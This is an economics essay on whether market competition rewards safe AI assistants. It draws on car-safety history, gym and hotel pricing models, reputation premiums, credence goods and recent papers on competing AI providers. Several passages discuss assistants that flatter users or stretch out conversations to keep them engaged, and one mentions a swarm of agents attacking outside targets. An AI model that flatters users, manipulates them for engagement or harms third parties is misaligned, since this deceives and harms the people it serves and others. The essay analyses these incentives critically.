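Being thrown from a car in a crash more than doubled the risk of serious injury, according to Cornell University research from the early 1950s described in *Seat Belts* (Ronan 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation. People had believed they would be safer if thrown clear, and they also feared that a belt would trap them in a fire or under water. Only 0.2 percent of crashes that caused injury involved a fire, and 0.3 percent ended in water. Wearing a belt was immediately uncomfortable and left stains on summer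 clothes, but it protected drivers only in an accident, which most did not expect to have.

Even a buyer who wanted a seat belt could not easily tell a good one from a bad one. In 1956 Consumers Union tested 39 brands, and two thirds failed. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The failures included belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard offered as options. Until a crash, a belt was close to a credence good, because years of daily use would not show whether it would hold.

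#### Ford's 1956 campaign

Ford was the first large carmaker to make safety a main selling point. Its 1956 models, which went on sale in September 1955, all had stronger door latches, a mirror less likely to shatter and a steering wheel that gave way gradually when a driver hit it. Seat belts and dashboard padding were optional, and Ford supplied them at cost. The company raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to almost $22 million and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures with pictures comparing crashed Fords and Chevrolets.

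In a national survey a month later, nearly 60 percent of car owners understood what the safety package was for and associated it with Ford. But Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales that winter, and in late January Ford's management told its publicists to play safety down. By late summer, Ford's advertisements did not mention safety.

The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* records that the campaign did not increase sales and that many in the industry concluded "Safety doesn't sell." Ronan argues that the figures show the opposite. Ford's car sales fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's market share rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, while that of General Motors, which owned Chevrolet, stayed at 50.8 percent. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from the automotive history site Mac's Motor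 City Garage, also finds little evidence that the campaign drove customers away.

Orders for the optional equipment are Ronan's best evidence. In a press release, Ford reported that buyers ordered padding on 45 percent of its 1956 cars, and that no option in its history had caught on so fast. In their first years, automatic transmission had reached 25 percent, tinted glass 6 percent and power steering 4 percent. The release also reported that about one buyer in seven ordered seat belts, though another count was 11 percent. Robert McNamara, then head of the Ford Division, told Congress that the company had suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers supplied.

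Both sides are partly right, because they are measuring different things. The orders show that many people who had already decided on a Ford would pay a little more for safety. Market share shows whether safety persuaded people to choose a Ford over a Chevrolet, but that effect was small at best. Padding cost only $16 and required no effort from the driver. Belts cost more and took effort on every trip, and at least six out of seven buyers did not order them, even after the most expensive safety campaign the industry had seen.

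The year was also a poor test. Ford had barely changed the look of its cars, while Chevrolet had restyled its range and was winning stock car races. Ford expected heavy losses, and some of its officials believed that the campaign had added 200,000 sales, though they had an interest in believing this. If Ford would have lost market share without the campaign, then keeping its share was a success.

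Sales may not have been the only reason for the retreat. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote that General Motors executives complained to former colleagues at Ford because they feared that talk of collisions would put people off driving and hurt every carmaker. If Nader is right, the campaign ended partly because a dominant rival objected to competing on safety, so its end is weak evidence of what customers wanted.

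Ford's campaign pushed rivals to respond. General Motors had argued publicly that belts might injure people and had said it would not offer them, but by late autumn 1955 it was offering them as an option. Other makers were giving safety more space in their advertisements. This is the kind of race to the top that Dario Amodei hopes for among AI companies. But probably no more than 5 to 7 percent of buyers of 1956 cars across the industry bought belts, and competition over safety faded when Ford stopped promoting it.

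Ronan holds that Ford's retreat delayed action on car safety by almost a decade, but is much too confident in claiming that 200,000 people died as a result. That figure is ten times Ford's own estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 people a year. It assumes that a longer campaign would have put a belt in every car and persuaded people to wear it. Nash's experience suggests that many would not have worn it.

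The safety parts that came with every 1956 Ford are a better guide to what Ford achieved, since they protected drivers whether or not they had thought about safety. Cornell researchers later found that the doors on these cars burst open up to 60 percent less often in accidents, and that the new steering wheel cut chest injuries in half.

### How far AI assistants resemble these products

The products differ in when the later cost came, who bore it, how easily buyers could see it, and whether anyone could trace the harm to a particular seller.

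| Product | Could buyers see the cost? | When did it come? | Who bore it? | Could they trace it to a seller? | What did buyers do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym contract | Yes, on every statement | Within months | The member | Yes | Overpaid and cancelled late |
| Fuel | Yes, with some arithmetic | Over years | Mostly the owner | Yes, to a model | Counted between 15 cents and the full dollar |
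| Social media habit | In part | Hours to years | The user | In part | Overused it, but less when they could set limits |
| Social media trap | Yes | As soon as someone left | Mainly people outside the platform | Yes, to a platform | Stayed, though some wished it gone |
| Car crash | Poorly | Rarely and without warning | People in the car, and others | Hard to separate from the driver's part | Mostly declined belts, often took padding |

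Social media most resembles AI assistants in timing, since both reward the user within seconds. But people who scroll too much often know it, while someone whose assistant has wrongly told him he was right in a quarrel has no similar sense that something is wrong. Limiting his screen time would not help much either, because the harm comes from what the assistant told him, and one short conversation may be enough to cause it. Assistants also do useful work, so cutting a person's use by a third could easily do more harm than good.

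The collective trap might reappear with AI assistants where people compete. A trainee programmer may believe that she would learn more by writing her own code, but still use an assistant because her colleagues do and her manager compares their output. Like the student on TikTok, she would be worse off quitting alone than continuing. People who use an assistant privately, to plan a meal or talk through a bad day, face much less of this pressure to keep using it.

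Fuel is the encouraging case, because on some estimates car buyers gave nearly full weight to fuel costs spread over many years. They were helped by a figure that a government agency had checked, every dealer displayed, and buyers could convert into dollars. Users of AI have no comparable measure of how much skill or how many friends they will lose in two years. AI products also keep changing. Hyundai's cars were the same before and after the scandal, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, so last year's experience with it may no longer apply.

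Prices would also respond less to what buyers learn about AI assistants. When buyers learned that a Hyundai used more fuel, its price fell. Many people pay nothing for their assistant, so bad news can drive users away but cannot lower the price. The maker of a safer free assistant also cannot charge a premium for its reputation, so its reward has to come from growth in users or from customers who pay.

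The Hyundai and Kia case also shows how hard it can be to measure a seller's penalty for misleading customers. The 1.2 percent fall compares the misrated cars with other cars, including unaffected models from the same two companies. If the scandal had damaged the whole brand, prices of both the misrated and unaffected models would have fallen, and the comparison would not have captured the damage. The figure measures what buyers thought of the mileage, but does not show how much trust the companies lost, which is the loss that economists' models of reputation depend on.

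A seller loses trust only if people connect the harm with its product. That connection is unusually easy to make in air travel, Ralston's favourite example. A plane crash is sudden and public. It kills passengers, so other customers can imagine themselves on board, and investigators look for the cause in a particular aircraft, crew or airline. A product recall also identifies the model at fault. But when a friendship ends after months of bad advice from an AI assistant, nobody investigates, and the user and the friend both played a part.

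Some harm from AI would be much easier to trace. Everyone who followed the story knows that the swarm of agents that attacked outside targets belonged to OpenAI. But the targets had not chosen the product, and the attack did not make it less useful to customers. Customers might still leave out of conscience or fear of being attacked next. An airline passenger has a more direct reason to leave after a crash, since he could be on the next flight.

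The history of cars suggests that safety may spread even when few buyers ask for it. Ford's stronger latches protected everyone who bought the car without making it less comfortable, while seat belts worked only if drivers chose to wear them on each trip. An AI company also chooses what its assistant does by default, and most protections against misuse by strangers are like the latches because ordinary users seldom notice them. An assistant that declines to flatter, or that makes a student attempt an essay before it helps, is more like the belt because the user feels the restraint every time and a rival can offer to remove it.

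## Economic theory: when competition serves short-sighted or uninformed buyers

Whether a company can profit from an assistant that restrains its users depends on what those users foresee and what they can find out. Economists have studied both factors in models of gyms, hotels and household goods. In these models, competition lowers prices but often doesn't reduce the costs that buyers misjudge.

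### Prices for people who misjudge themselves

DellaVigna and Malmendier, who analysed the gym records, also published a model in 2004 of how firms price products for present-biased customers. It distinguishes investment goods, such as gym visits, which take effort now and bring benefits later, from leisure goods, such as credit card shopping, which give pleasure now and cost something later. In the model, a firm charges a fixed joining fee and a price for each use. The most profitable price per use is below the firm's cost per use for an investment good and above it for a leisure good.

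Sellers can profit when naive customers misjudge how often they will use a product. Suppose a woman joining a gym expects to go nine times a month but goes only four. If the gym cuts its price per visit by $1, she expects to save $9 and will accept a monthly fee that is $9 higher. The cut costs the gym only $4, so it gains $5. With leisure goods, customers underestimate their use. A man who expects to use a product four times a month but uses it nine times will accept an extra $1 per use in exchange for $4 off the monthly fee. The seller collects $9 more in usage charges, so it also gains $5.

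These gains run out once the price per use is far enough from cost, because a high price puts off profitable uses and a low one brings in visits at a loss. For a fully naive customer, the most profitable price satisfies

p − a = (n − n̂)/s

Here p is the price per use, a is the firm's cost per use, n is how often the customer will actually use the product, n̂ is how often she expects to use it, and s is the number of uses the firm loses when the price rises by one unit. The number of competitors does not appear because a monopolist and a firm with many rivals both choose the p that maximises the sum of the firm's profit and the benefit the customer expects. Competition affects only how that sum is divided, since rivals cut the joining fee until their profits disappear but leave the price per use unchanged.

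The earlier example of the two assistants shows how this affects a user. Suppose one subscription offers both as modes, and the user picks one each day. The quick mode, like A, gives 10 units of benefit now and 5 of harm later, while the careful mode, like B, gives 6 units of benefit and no harm. A naive user with β at 0.7 signs up expecting to use the careful mode. But when he chooses each day, the quick mode is worth 6.5 to him and the careful one 6, so he will still choose the quick mode if the company adds a surcharge of almost half a unit. If the company keeps the surcharge, he ends up with about 4.5 units a day before the basic fee. If competition forces the company to return the surcharge through a lower fee, he gets 5.

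He would get 6 from a rival that sold only the careful mode, but he turns that rival down. He expects to use the careful mode either way, and the rival charges half a unit a day more because it has no surcharges to fund a discount. A sophisticated user foresees that she would give in to the quick mode and get only 5, so she picks the rival, and competition serves her well. Partial naivety would probably be enough to spoil this result. The participants in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment understood at most 24 percent of their present bias, and a user with that much insight would expect to act as if his β were about 0.93. He would expect to value the quick mode at about 4.9 after the surcharge, and so to choose the careful mode.

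A surcharge at least discourages some of the overuse. Most consumer assistants are free or cost a flat monthly fee, so the price doesn't discourage a fourth hour of conversation. Under a flat fee, that hour uses computing power and brings in no extra money, so the company has some reason to want lighter use. A company that sells advertising, however, earns more from every extra hour.

The model's prediction is less pessimistic for investment goods, such as an assistant that makes students attempt an essay before it helps. Students who overestimate their diligence will readily subscribe, so companies will offer the tool, but many subscribers will hardly use it.

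DellaVigna and Malmendier also predict that firms will delay fees and make leaving difficult, because naive customers underestimate how likely they are to renew. Credit card and gambling contracts fit the theory, but firms might have other reasons for them, such as charging more to customers who are willing to pay more.

### Hidden costs and the rival who reveals them

Some buyers overlook certain costs. Gabaix and Laibson, in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, ask why companies hide such costs even when advertising them would be free. Over a home printer's life, the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer, but in one survey only 3 percent of owners claimed to have known the printing cost when they bought. On Hewlett-Packard's website, finding that cost took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding any other fact about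 the printer.

Gabaix and Laibson quote the economist Carl Shapiro, who argued in 1995 that competition should end the practice of selling equipment cheaply and overcharging for supplies. A manufacturer could raise the price of its equipment, cut the price of its supplies, and tell buyers that the total was no higher than elsewhere. Buyers who understood the offer would switch.

The hotel example in Gabaix and Laibson shows how this can fail. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests do not think about extras when they book, and each spends $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes Hilton's revenue down to its costs, so it sells the room for $80. A rival called Transparent tells everyone about Hilton's extras, offers its own for free, and charges the full $100 for the room.

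A guest who believes the advertisement could switch to Transparent and pay $100. She could also book Hilton at $80, bring a mobile phone, and take a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking, with $10 worth of inconvenience. Hilton then costs her $90 in all, so she stays there. Transparent's advertisement has taught Hilton's guests to save money, which hurts Hilton but brings Transparent no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. The result holds whatever the advertisement costs and however many people see it.

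The room price depends on how many guests overlook the extras, because their spending on extras subsidizes the room. If a share α of guests overlook them, extras bring in an average of 20α dollars per room, and competition sets the room price at 100 − 20α dollars. An informed guest pays that price and bears an inconvenience equivalent to $10.

| Share of guests who overlook the extras | Room price | Total for an uninformed guest | Total for an informed guest | Would an informed guest move to Transparent at $100? |
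|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 | No |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 | No |
| 30% | $94 | $114 | $104 | Yes |

Hiding the price of the extras is profitable only when more than half of buyers are uninformed. That threshold is the $10 cost of avoiding the extras divided by their $20 price. Below it, the prices in the table cannot last, because hotels cut the extras to $10, advertise the lower price, and sell them to everyone. Shapiro's argument therefore holds where most buyers are informed, or where the hidden cost is expensive to avoid.

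Hiding can also end when buyers learn from experience. In an extended version of the model, buyers meet the extra charge repeatedly and eventually learn about it. If there are ten such occasions, with the same $10 and $20, and buyers learn after eight, hiding can survive as long as at least 62.5 percent of them start out uninformed. If they learn after two, hiding can't survive even when everyone starts out uninformed. A study cited by Gabaix and Laibson found that bank customers get better at avoiding fees the longer they hold an account. But new customers keep arriving, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges. Long-run harm from AI is by definition slow to appear, so users learn about it late.

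The $20 a guest spends on extras goes to the hotel and makes the room cheaper, but an AI company earns nothing directly from harm such as a user's lost skills. It profits from later harm only if whatever causes the harm also attracts users, brings them back or saves the company money.

The curse of debiasing can still apply. Suppose a patient user of assistant A has not noticed its 5 units of later harm, and the maker of assistant B warns him. He may find a way to keep using A and avoid the harm, perhaps by drafting his essays before he asks for help or by telling the assistant to attack his arguments. If this takes effort worth 2 units, A is worth 8 to him and B only 6, so he stays with A. The warning has helped him but earned B's maker nothing. He switches only if avoiding the harm would take effort worth more than 4 units, so a company gains most from warning about harms that careful users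 cannot avoid on their own.

### What a reputation has to earn

A company may still keep its product safe to protect its reputation. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when that motive is strong enough. In the model, buyers cannot check quality before they buy and cannot go to court, but they freely tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

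Even then, a firm that sells at cost will cheat, because it earns nothing on future sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave. To keep it honest, buyers have to keep paying more than quality costs. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith noticed something similar in 1776, when he wrote that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, builds his theory on the same temptation to cut quality and profit "before buyers catch on".

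A simple version of the argument takes a few lines. Making a product safe costs a firm c in every period. Buyers who believe that the product is safe pay a reputation premium of p in every period. A firm that secretly drops the safety measures saves c, but buyers find out after T periods, and from then on it earns nothing. The firm multiplies income by its discount factor d for each period of delay. Staying safe forever is worth

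(p − c)/(1 − d)

and cheating is worth p in each of the first T periods, which comes to

p(1 − dᵀ)/(1 − d)

Staying safe is at least as profitable when p − c ≥ p(1 − dᵀ), which simplifies to

p ≥ c/dᵀ

With d at 0.9, the premium has to be at least this large:

| Periods until buyers find out | Smallest premium that keeps the firm safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1c |
| 2 | 1.2c |
| 5 | 1.7c |
| 10 | 2.9c |
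| 20 | 8.2c |

With a delay of ten periods, a premium of twice the cost is too small to keep the firm from cheating. If c is 1, staying safe is worth 10 to the firm and cheating is worth 13. A premium of three times the cost is just enough, because staying safe is then worth 20 and cheating about 19.5. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the working paper behind Shapiro's article, derives the same relationship between delay and the required premium for a market with many levels of quality.

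If a period is a year, these numbers are more favorable to reputation than they first look. A trainee programmer who discovers after two years that she cannot debug a program alone has suffered real harm, but the premium needed to deter a firm from causing it is only 1.2c. Delay becomes a serious obstacle over decades, or when a firm is much more impatient than d = 0.9 implies.

#### What the formula assumes

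The formula assumes that cheating is always discovered on schedule, that the firm still exists when it is, and that every customer then leaves for good. Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating firm cannot reopen under another name in the same industry. The assumption that the firm survives matters a great deal in a young industry. If a firm has a 20 percent chance each year of failing for unrelated reasons, its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.72. The premium needed then rises to 1.9c for a two-year delay and almost 27c for a ten-year delay.

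A price premium cannot keep a firm honest if the firm has a known end date. In its last period, the firm has no future sales to protect, so it cheats whatever price buyers pay. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay a premium in that period. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler note that this unravelling requires a date that everyone knows. Ordinary uncertainty about how long a firm will last raises the premium needed to prevent cheating, but the mechanism still works.

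Buyers must also be willing to pay the premium. Klein and Leffler point out that if it exceeds what the extra quality is worth to buyers, nobody supplies that quality. In the example of the two assistants, a patient and informed user would pay at most one unit more for B than for A. If safety costs 0.4 units, the premium for a two-year delay is about 0.5, and a market for B can exist. For a ten-year delay the premium is 1.15, and the market fails even though every buyer is patient and would pay more than safety costs. A user with β at 0.7 would pay nothing extra for B when choosing, however good its maker's reputation.

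For the maker of a free assistant, p is any extra income that trust brings in, from advertising or from users who later buy a paid plan.

### When quality never shows

How long buyers take to discover a product's quality matters less than whether they ever discover it. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, sorts products by what buyers can learn. Buyers already know what petrol is, can inspect clothes before paying, and find out whether a wine is good once they open it. With credence goods, such as many medical treatments and repairs, they may never find out whether what they bought was good. The argument from reputation therefore applies much better to wine than to medicine.

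Shapiro allows for this by giving buyers only some chance, h, of noticing bad quality in each period. The premium then has to be

p = c(1 + r/h)

where r is the firm's interest rate, about 0.11 when d is 0.9. If buyers are certain to notice within one period, h is 1 and the premium is 1.1c, as before. At a 10 percent chance per period it is 2.1c, at 1 percent it is 12c, and at one in a thousand it is 112c. As h approaches zero, no premium is large enough. Shapiro's own example of something hard to detect even after purchase is a product's safety features.

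The evidence from existing credence goods is mixed. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews field experiments in which researchers posed as customers. In one study, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended some. In another, more than half of the repairs by car mechanics were unnecessary. In a third, about 45 percent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 percent overcharged. These sellers had many competitors, so competition alone did not keep them honest. However, most of the dentists and a little over half of the drivers gave up an easy profit. The 130 honest dentists suggest that Klein and Leffler are too pessimistic in assuming that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake.

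In theory, a market for credence goods can keep sellers honest without punishing anyone. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows that the market can eliminate cheating if customers have similar needs, commit to one expert's advice, and can either verify which service they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Suppose a car's cooler leaks, and the owner can see whether the mechanic replaced the whole cooler or only a gasket but does not know which repair the car needed. Competition then leads mechanics to earn the same profit on both repairs, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one.

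Users of an AI assistant are in a similar position to a mechanic's customers. They can read the answer they got, but they often cannot tell whether it was the one they needed. A company that earned the same from candid and flattering answers would have no motive to flatter, just as a mechanic who earns the same from every repair has no motive to recommend the wrong one. But assistants do not charge separately for candid answers, so competition cannot adjust prices to make the two equally profitable. If flattered users come back more often, flattery earns the company more.

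### When reviewers, informed buyers and big brands can help

The most direct remedy is to find cheating sooner. A reviewer who exposed a fault after one period instead of ten would cut the premium from 2.9c to 1.1c. A reviewer who could detect faults that users never notice would turn a credence good into something closer to an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge after using it. This works when someone can measure the fault before it causes harm and buyers believe the result. Testers can give several assistants the same bad argument in an afternoon and count how many praise it. Finding out whether a year of such praise has led people to lose friends takes at least a year, and by then the company may have changed the model.

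Gabaix and Laibson expect magazines such as *Consumer Reports* to help expose hidden costs sooner, but they doubt that reviewers will be enough. Non-profit reviewers may lack money, and commercial ones may have reasons to give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for example, tend to recommend actively managed portfolios, which give readers a reason to keep buying the magazine. Buyers then have to work out which adviser to trust, which can be as hard as judging the original product.

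Repeat purchase helps when buyers learn something between one purchase and the next. People use assistants so often that a company can lose them at any moment, which pushes it to avoid errors they notice, such as wrong train times and broken code. Frequent use adds very little pressure when the harm builds up unseen. A user may open an assistant a thousand times before noticing that his writing has got worse, and until then the decline gives him no reason to leave.

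#### Informed buyers who protect the rest

A company can have a financial reason to make its product safe even if only some users are well informed. Suppose it earns a margin of m on each user, safety would cost c per user, and a share s of users would notice an unsafe product and leave. The company earns m − c on every user if the product is safe, and m on only the remaining 1 − s if it isn't. Making the product safe is at least as profitable when s is at least c/m. A company that earns 5 units per user and could make its product safe for half a unit will therefore do so once 10 percent of users would notice and leave, which protects the other 90 percent too.

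Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, surveys models in which careful buyers protect careless ones and others in which they gain at the careless buyers' expense. When sellers offer everyone the same deal, careful buyers force them to make it a decent one. When sellers can earn extra from careless buyers, as in the Hilton example, that money subsidizes the careful buyers, who then have no wish to end the practice.

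Critical users of AI products may or may not protect other users. If every user gets the same model, a company that loses its most critical users has to improve the model for everyone. If the company adds a setting that turns flattery off, the critical users turn it off and stay, and the company can keep flattering everyone else. The setting helps those who use it but removes their pressure on the company to improve the model for other users.

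Another weakness of relying on alert buyers is that people would rather leave the checking to others. In Armstrong's example, two sellers offer a product that costs nothing to make, and finding out both prices takes effort worth 5 percent of the product's value. About 95 percent of buyers make the effort, and everyone's total outlay is around 10 percent of the product's value. Buyers can never all check, because the sellers would then charge the same low price and nobody would gain by checking.

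If a regulator now caps the price at 25 percent of the product's value to protect the few who pay far more, checking prices is no longer worthwhile, so nobody checks and everyone pays 25 percent. The example concerns prices, which are much easier to check than safety. But the same thing could happen with AI if users took a basic safety rule as a reason to stop reading reviews.

Shapiro identifies a benefit of minimum standards. A firm cannot cut quality below the legal minimum, so cheating saves it less, and buyers can keep it honest with a smaller premium. In the simple model above, if a standard required every firm to do half of the safety work, the premium for a ten-period delay would fall from 2.9c to 1.9c.

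#### Brands with much to lose

A well-known name works like a deposit that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete for the premium by spending on things they could not resell, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the excess profit and lets buyers see how much the firm would lose by cheating. On this view, buyers can learn something even from an advertisement that contains no information about the product, because a firm that planned to cheat and disappear would have wasted the money.

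A firm also stands to lose profits from other products that depend on the same name, and in the simple model these count in the same way as the premium. With a delay of ten periods, the firm must have at least 2.9c a period at stake, so if it earns 2c a period elsewhere under the same name, a premium that just covers the cost of safety is enough. A large company that sells phones, email and an assistant therefore has more reason to be careful than a start-up with a single app, provided that a scandal over the assistant would drive people away from its email.

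Even a large deposit does little to deter cheating when customers cannot tell which firm made a product. Klein and Leffler note that when one firm cheats on quality, the whole industry then loses sales, and the cheat bears only a small part of the loss. Something similar could happen if people harmed by one AI assistant came to distrust AI in general. Careful companies would lose customers along with the careless one, and each company would have less reason to be careful.

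Concern for its brand also gives a company reason to protect strangers only as far as its customers care about them, since customers are the ones who can take their money elsewhere. And because a company can lose no more than it is worth, its owners would lose no more in a disaster that did a hundred times that much damage than in one that just bankrupted the company.

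## Models of competition between AI companies

A company that wants to keep its users' trust still has to find out what they want, and most online companies do this by watching what users do. Economists and computer scientists have modelled when this method gives companies the wrong answer, and when competition corrects the error.

### A platform that learns from behaviour

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but sees only how long they stay. The model leaves out the profit motive by design. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who ate them may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

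Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. When a post or video tempts the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the platform at all, and it foresees how the impulsive self will behave.

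Each item is worth v to her until she has had enough, and takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, she stays only as long as items keep tempting her, which each does with probability p, the content's "moreishness". The expected number of items in a visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit of the visit to her is

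S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the items she wanted and the second covers those she stayed for against her better judgement. If v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | None, because she stays away | 0 |

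In one numerical example, a platform raises the moreishness of its content, p, which is how strongly the content tempts a user to keep going. Visits grow steadily longer until p reaches 0.8. They are then three times as long as at the start, but the user gains nothing from them. If the platform raises p any further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the longest visits always leave the user with no benefit.

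The platform cannot tell from the length of visits alone whether a change has helped or harmed the user. If it had instead improved its content so that she wanted more of it, q would have risen to two thirds and p would have stayed at 0. Visits would also have grown from two items to three, but her benefit would have risen from 4 to 6.

Long visits are a good guide to how much users value a platform when none of its content is very hard to stop consuming and all of it is about equally valuable. They also mislead when content takes more time and provides less value, such as a series of instructional videos that could have been one short video, or an assistant's answer spread over several replies. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms ask some users how satisfied they are, count how many people visit as well as how long they stay, and insert breaks to see who leaves when given a moment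 to think.

This model has only one platform, and a rival would help the user a great deal. If a rival offered the same content with p at 0.5 instead of 0.8, she would gain 3 units from the rival and nothing from the original platform, so she would switch. Each platform could then win her by being slightly less moreish than the other, until p fell to 0 and she gained the full 4 units.

This depends on her foresight. Augenblick and Rabin found that people foresee little of their own present bias, so suppose she expects only a quarter of the items she will regret. Suppose also that the platform with p at 0.8 offers items worth 3.6 instead of 3, since tempting content is often more enjoyable. She expects a benefit of 4.2 from that platform and chooses it over a harmless rival that would give her 4, but she actually gets 1.2.

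A user might also try to teach the system what she wants. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies what this takes, using examples such as a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies prolong the conversation and delay progress. Suppose an affirming reply holds a user for ten minutes and a more useful one for five. A system that maximises conversation time will change its approach only if she turns away from affirming replies more than half the time, and each time she gives up any benefit the reply would have had. Shirali finds that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the system ends up steering the others. A button that lets users register disinterest with an extra click greatly reduces the foresight they need.

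### Companies whose biases cancel out

Competition can help more when companies want different things. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who consults AI models from several providers that each want to influence what she does. One example is a doctor who consults models that drug companies own or sponsor.

Suppose drug X would do a patient 6 units of good and drug Y would do 8, but the doctor does not know this. The maker of each drug offers her an AI model. Both companies care about the patient, but each also gains 3 units if she prescribes its own drug.

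| | Value to the doctor | Value to company X | Value to company Y | Average of the two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Drug Y | 8 | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |

Company X wants the doctor to prescribe the worse drug to this patient, and company Y would want the same for some other patients. But the average value the two companies place on each option is the value the doctor places on it plus 1.5. Adding the same amount to every option doesn't change which one ranks highest, so the companies' average favors the same drug as the doctor's own goal.

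The convex hull of the companies' goals is the set of all weighted averages of those goals, with no negative weights. With two companies it is like the line between two points, and with three it is like a filled triangle. In the example, company X values drug Y at 1 unit less than drug X, company Y values it at 5 units more, and the doctor values it at 2 units more, so her goal is halfway between the companies' goals. The theorem applies exactly only if the same weights work for every patient and treatment.

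Collina and colleagues prove that, in this case, the doctor does as well as she would with one perfectly aligned model, provided no company would gain by changing its model alone. If the best weighted average misses her goal by at most ε, she does at most 2ε worse than that.

The proof is short when the doctor tries all the models and then uses the best one. Suppose she were doing worse than she would with an aligned model. Any company could offer her an aligned model, and she would choose it. Since no company gains by changing its model, each must already be doing at least as well as it would if she used the aligned one. The weighted average of the companies' goals must therefore also be at least as high as it would be with the aligned model. But that average equals her own goal plus a constant, so she must be doing at least as well too, which contradicts the assumption. In the example,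 if both models recommended drug X, company Y would gain 5 units by telling the truth.

#### What breaks the result

This argument fails if all the companies share a bias. Suppose some patients need no drug. For one such patient, no treatment is worth 9 units, drug Y is worth 8 and drug X is worth 6. Each company now also gains 2 units from any prescription. Company X values drug Y at 10, company Y values it at 13, and both value no treatment at 9, so every weighted average of their goals ranks drug Y above no treatment. Neither company gains by telling the doctor that the patient needs no drug, so competition does not reveal this. Flattery would be a shared bias of this kind if it brought users back to every company's assistant.

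The theorem also assumes that companies care about what the user does, regardless of which model she consults. Company Y benefits equally if the doctor prescribes its drug on the advice of a rival's model. A company that sells assistants to the public cares much more about whether people use its own assistant than about what they do afterward. Competition then pushes it to offer whatever looks best to users when they choose an assistant. If users give later harm only 70 percent of its weight, companies will compete to serve that preference.

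The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and draws correct conclusions from what it tells her. Collina and colleagues prove a version for a user who sometimes picks a worse action, and they acknowledge that the analysis is highly stylised. But if advice is a credence good, she cannot work out which model serves her best, and the argument fails because it depends on her switching to that model.

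Biases might cancel even if no company intends them to. If each company tries to match the user's goal but errs in a random direction, the errors tend to average out as the number of models grows. To test this, Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense would, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways. The best weighted average of the 100 variants had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variant. In a test against real viewers' film ratings, the reduction was about 71 percent.

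A combination of nine language models also matched Americans' survey answers better than any single model did. These tests show that good combinations can exist, which is the theorem's main assumption, but not that the biases of companies competing for customers would cancel out. Companies that train on similar data and user ratings could easily be biased in the same direction.

#### One model for everyone or one for each user

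Real users also differ in what they want. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users and compares markets where companies can give each user a different model with markets where everyone gets the same one. An assistant that remembers past conversations is a partial example of the first kind.

With personal models, each user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model that knows only what all the companies know. This holds if the companies' interests can be split up user by user and the biases cancel for each user separately. With a single shared model, this condition is not enough, because a company may withhold information that would help one user if another would act on it in a way the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which every company does this and nobody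 learns anything useful. Requiring each company's goal to be a combination of its users' goals, together with some further assumptions, rules such cases out. This stricter condition fitted the survey data about 40 percent less well than the weaker one.

This argument seems to conflict with the earlier one, that critical users protect the others only when everybody gets the same model, because the two rest on different assumptions about users. Collina and colleagues assume that every user judges models well, so nobody depends on other users' vigilance for protection. The earlier argument still holds where many users judge badly.

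### Businesses that build on another company's model

Many people use AI through businesses that build their services on another company's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, examines who pays for safety in that arrangement. In his example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If it does, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, so accidents add to its business costs.

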